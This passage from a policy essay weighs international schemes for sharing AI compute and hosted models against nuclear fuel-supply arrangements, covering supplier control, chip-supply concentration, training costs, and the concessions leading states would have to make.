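Supporters can answer that remote access is easier to control than anything in the nuclear schemes. A customer cannot seize a data centre in another country, whereas a host can seize a black-box enrichment plant on its own territory. The supplier would also have more warning. An enrichment plant that supplies one reactor could turn fuel into enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in six days, plus the time needed to re-pipe the plant, while a training run the size of GPT-4's would take 61 days on the 10,000 chips. This advantage depends on limiting how many chips a customer uses at once, because the Atlanta site could finish the same run in little more than a day. The supplier also has to revoke access before the customer downloads the finished weights.

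The concentration of the chip industry is another advantage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, compared with one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. O'Keefe writes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90% of advanced AI chips and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to print them. A. Q. Khan could copy centrifuge designs and find workshops to make the parts, but a stolen chip design would be of little use without a factory like TSMC's. Over time, though, restrictions encourage other countries to build their own supply chains, as China is trying to do.

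Frontier training is also too expensive for most countries. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars each, and spending on large training runs is growing 2.4-fold a year. Those figures count only the share of the hardware's working life used to train each model, so a country that had to buy the hardware would pay much more at the start. This would make shared access attractive to poorer countries, but most of them could not have built a frontier programme anyway. The UAE spent about $20 billion on its reactors, and a government that can spend that much could afford a large national cluster. The scheme would matter most for countries between these extremes, which could barely afford a programme and would prefer not to pay for one.

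### The design that survives best

The most promising design would guarantee access to hosted models and lend only small, metered amounts of raw compute, mainly for adapting models to local needs. Several companies in more than one country would provide the service, so no single government could end it. The guarantee would include dedicated capacity for running models, which O'Keefe suggests as one way to share the benefits of AI. It would not include large numbers of chips or the weights of the most advanced closed models.

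Open-weight models could provide the reserve that remote compute lacks. A country could keep a recent model and enough chips at home to run its essential services through a dispute. Unlike stored uranium, the model would become outdated, but the country could replace it whenever a developer published a better one. The stock of chips would have to be small, since chips that run a model can also train one. Use of the model would also be hard to control, because users can remove an open-weight model's safety restrictions.

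In return, members could agree not to train models above a set level while the guarantee lasted. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a "club approach" in which countries would have to follow common rules on compute to get the latest chips, though it warns of significant risks that need further study. A temporary promise would be easier to accept than permanent renunciation, but it would still fail with a government that wanted its own frontier model for the sake of having one.

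The leading states would have to give up a good deal to make the offer credible:

- They would limit the grounds for suspending access to violations of the agreement and let an outside body decide whether one had occurred.
- They would reserve capacity for foreign customers even when their own companies were short of it.
- They would offer models close to their best, since a country has little reason to forgo training in exchange for something worse than it can download free.
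- They would accept checks on their own largest training runs, or the agreement would restrict only the countries that were already behind.

The United States currently grants access to chips as a reward, as it did for the UAE, and keeps the power to withdraw it. Giving up that power would reduce Washington's influence over its partners, and checks on US training runs would require a similar concession from China. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests enforcing part of such an agreement with hardware that would block a developer from deploying a new model until it had shared the model with agreed partners, possibly for a market price. A leading state would have to accept those devices in its own data centres before it could expect other countries to rely on them.
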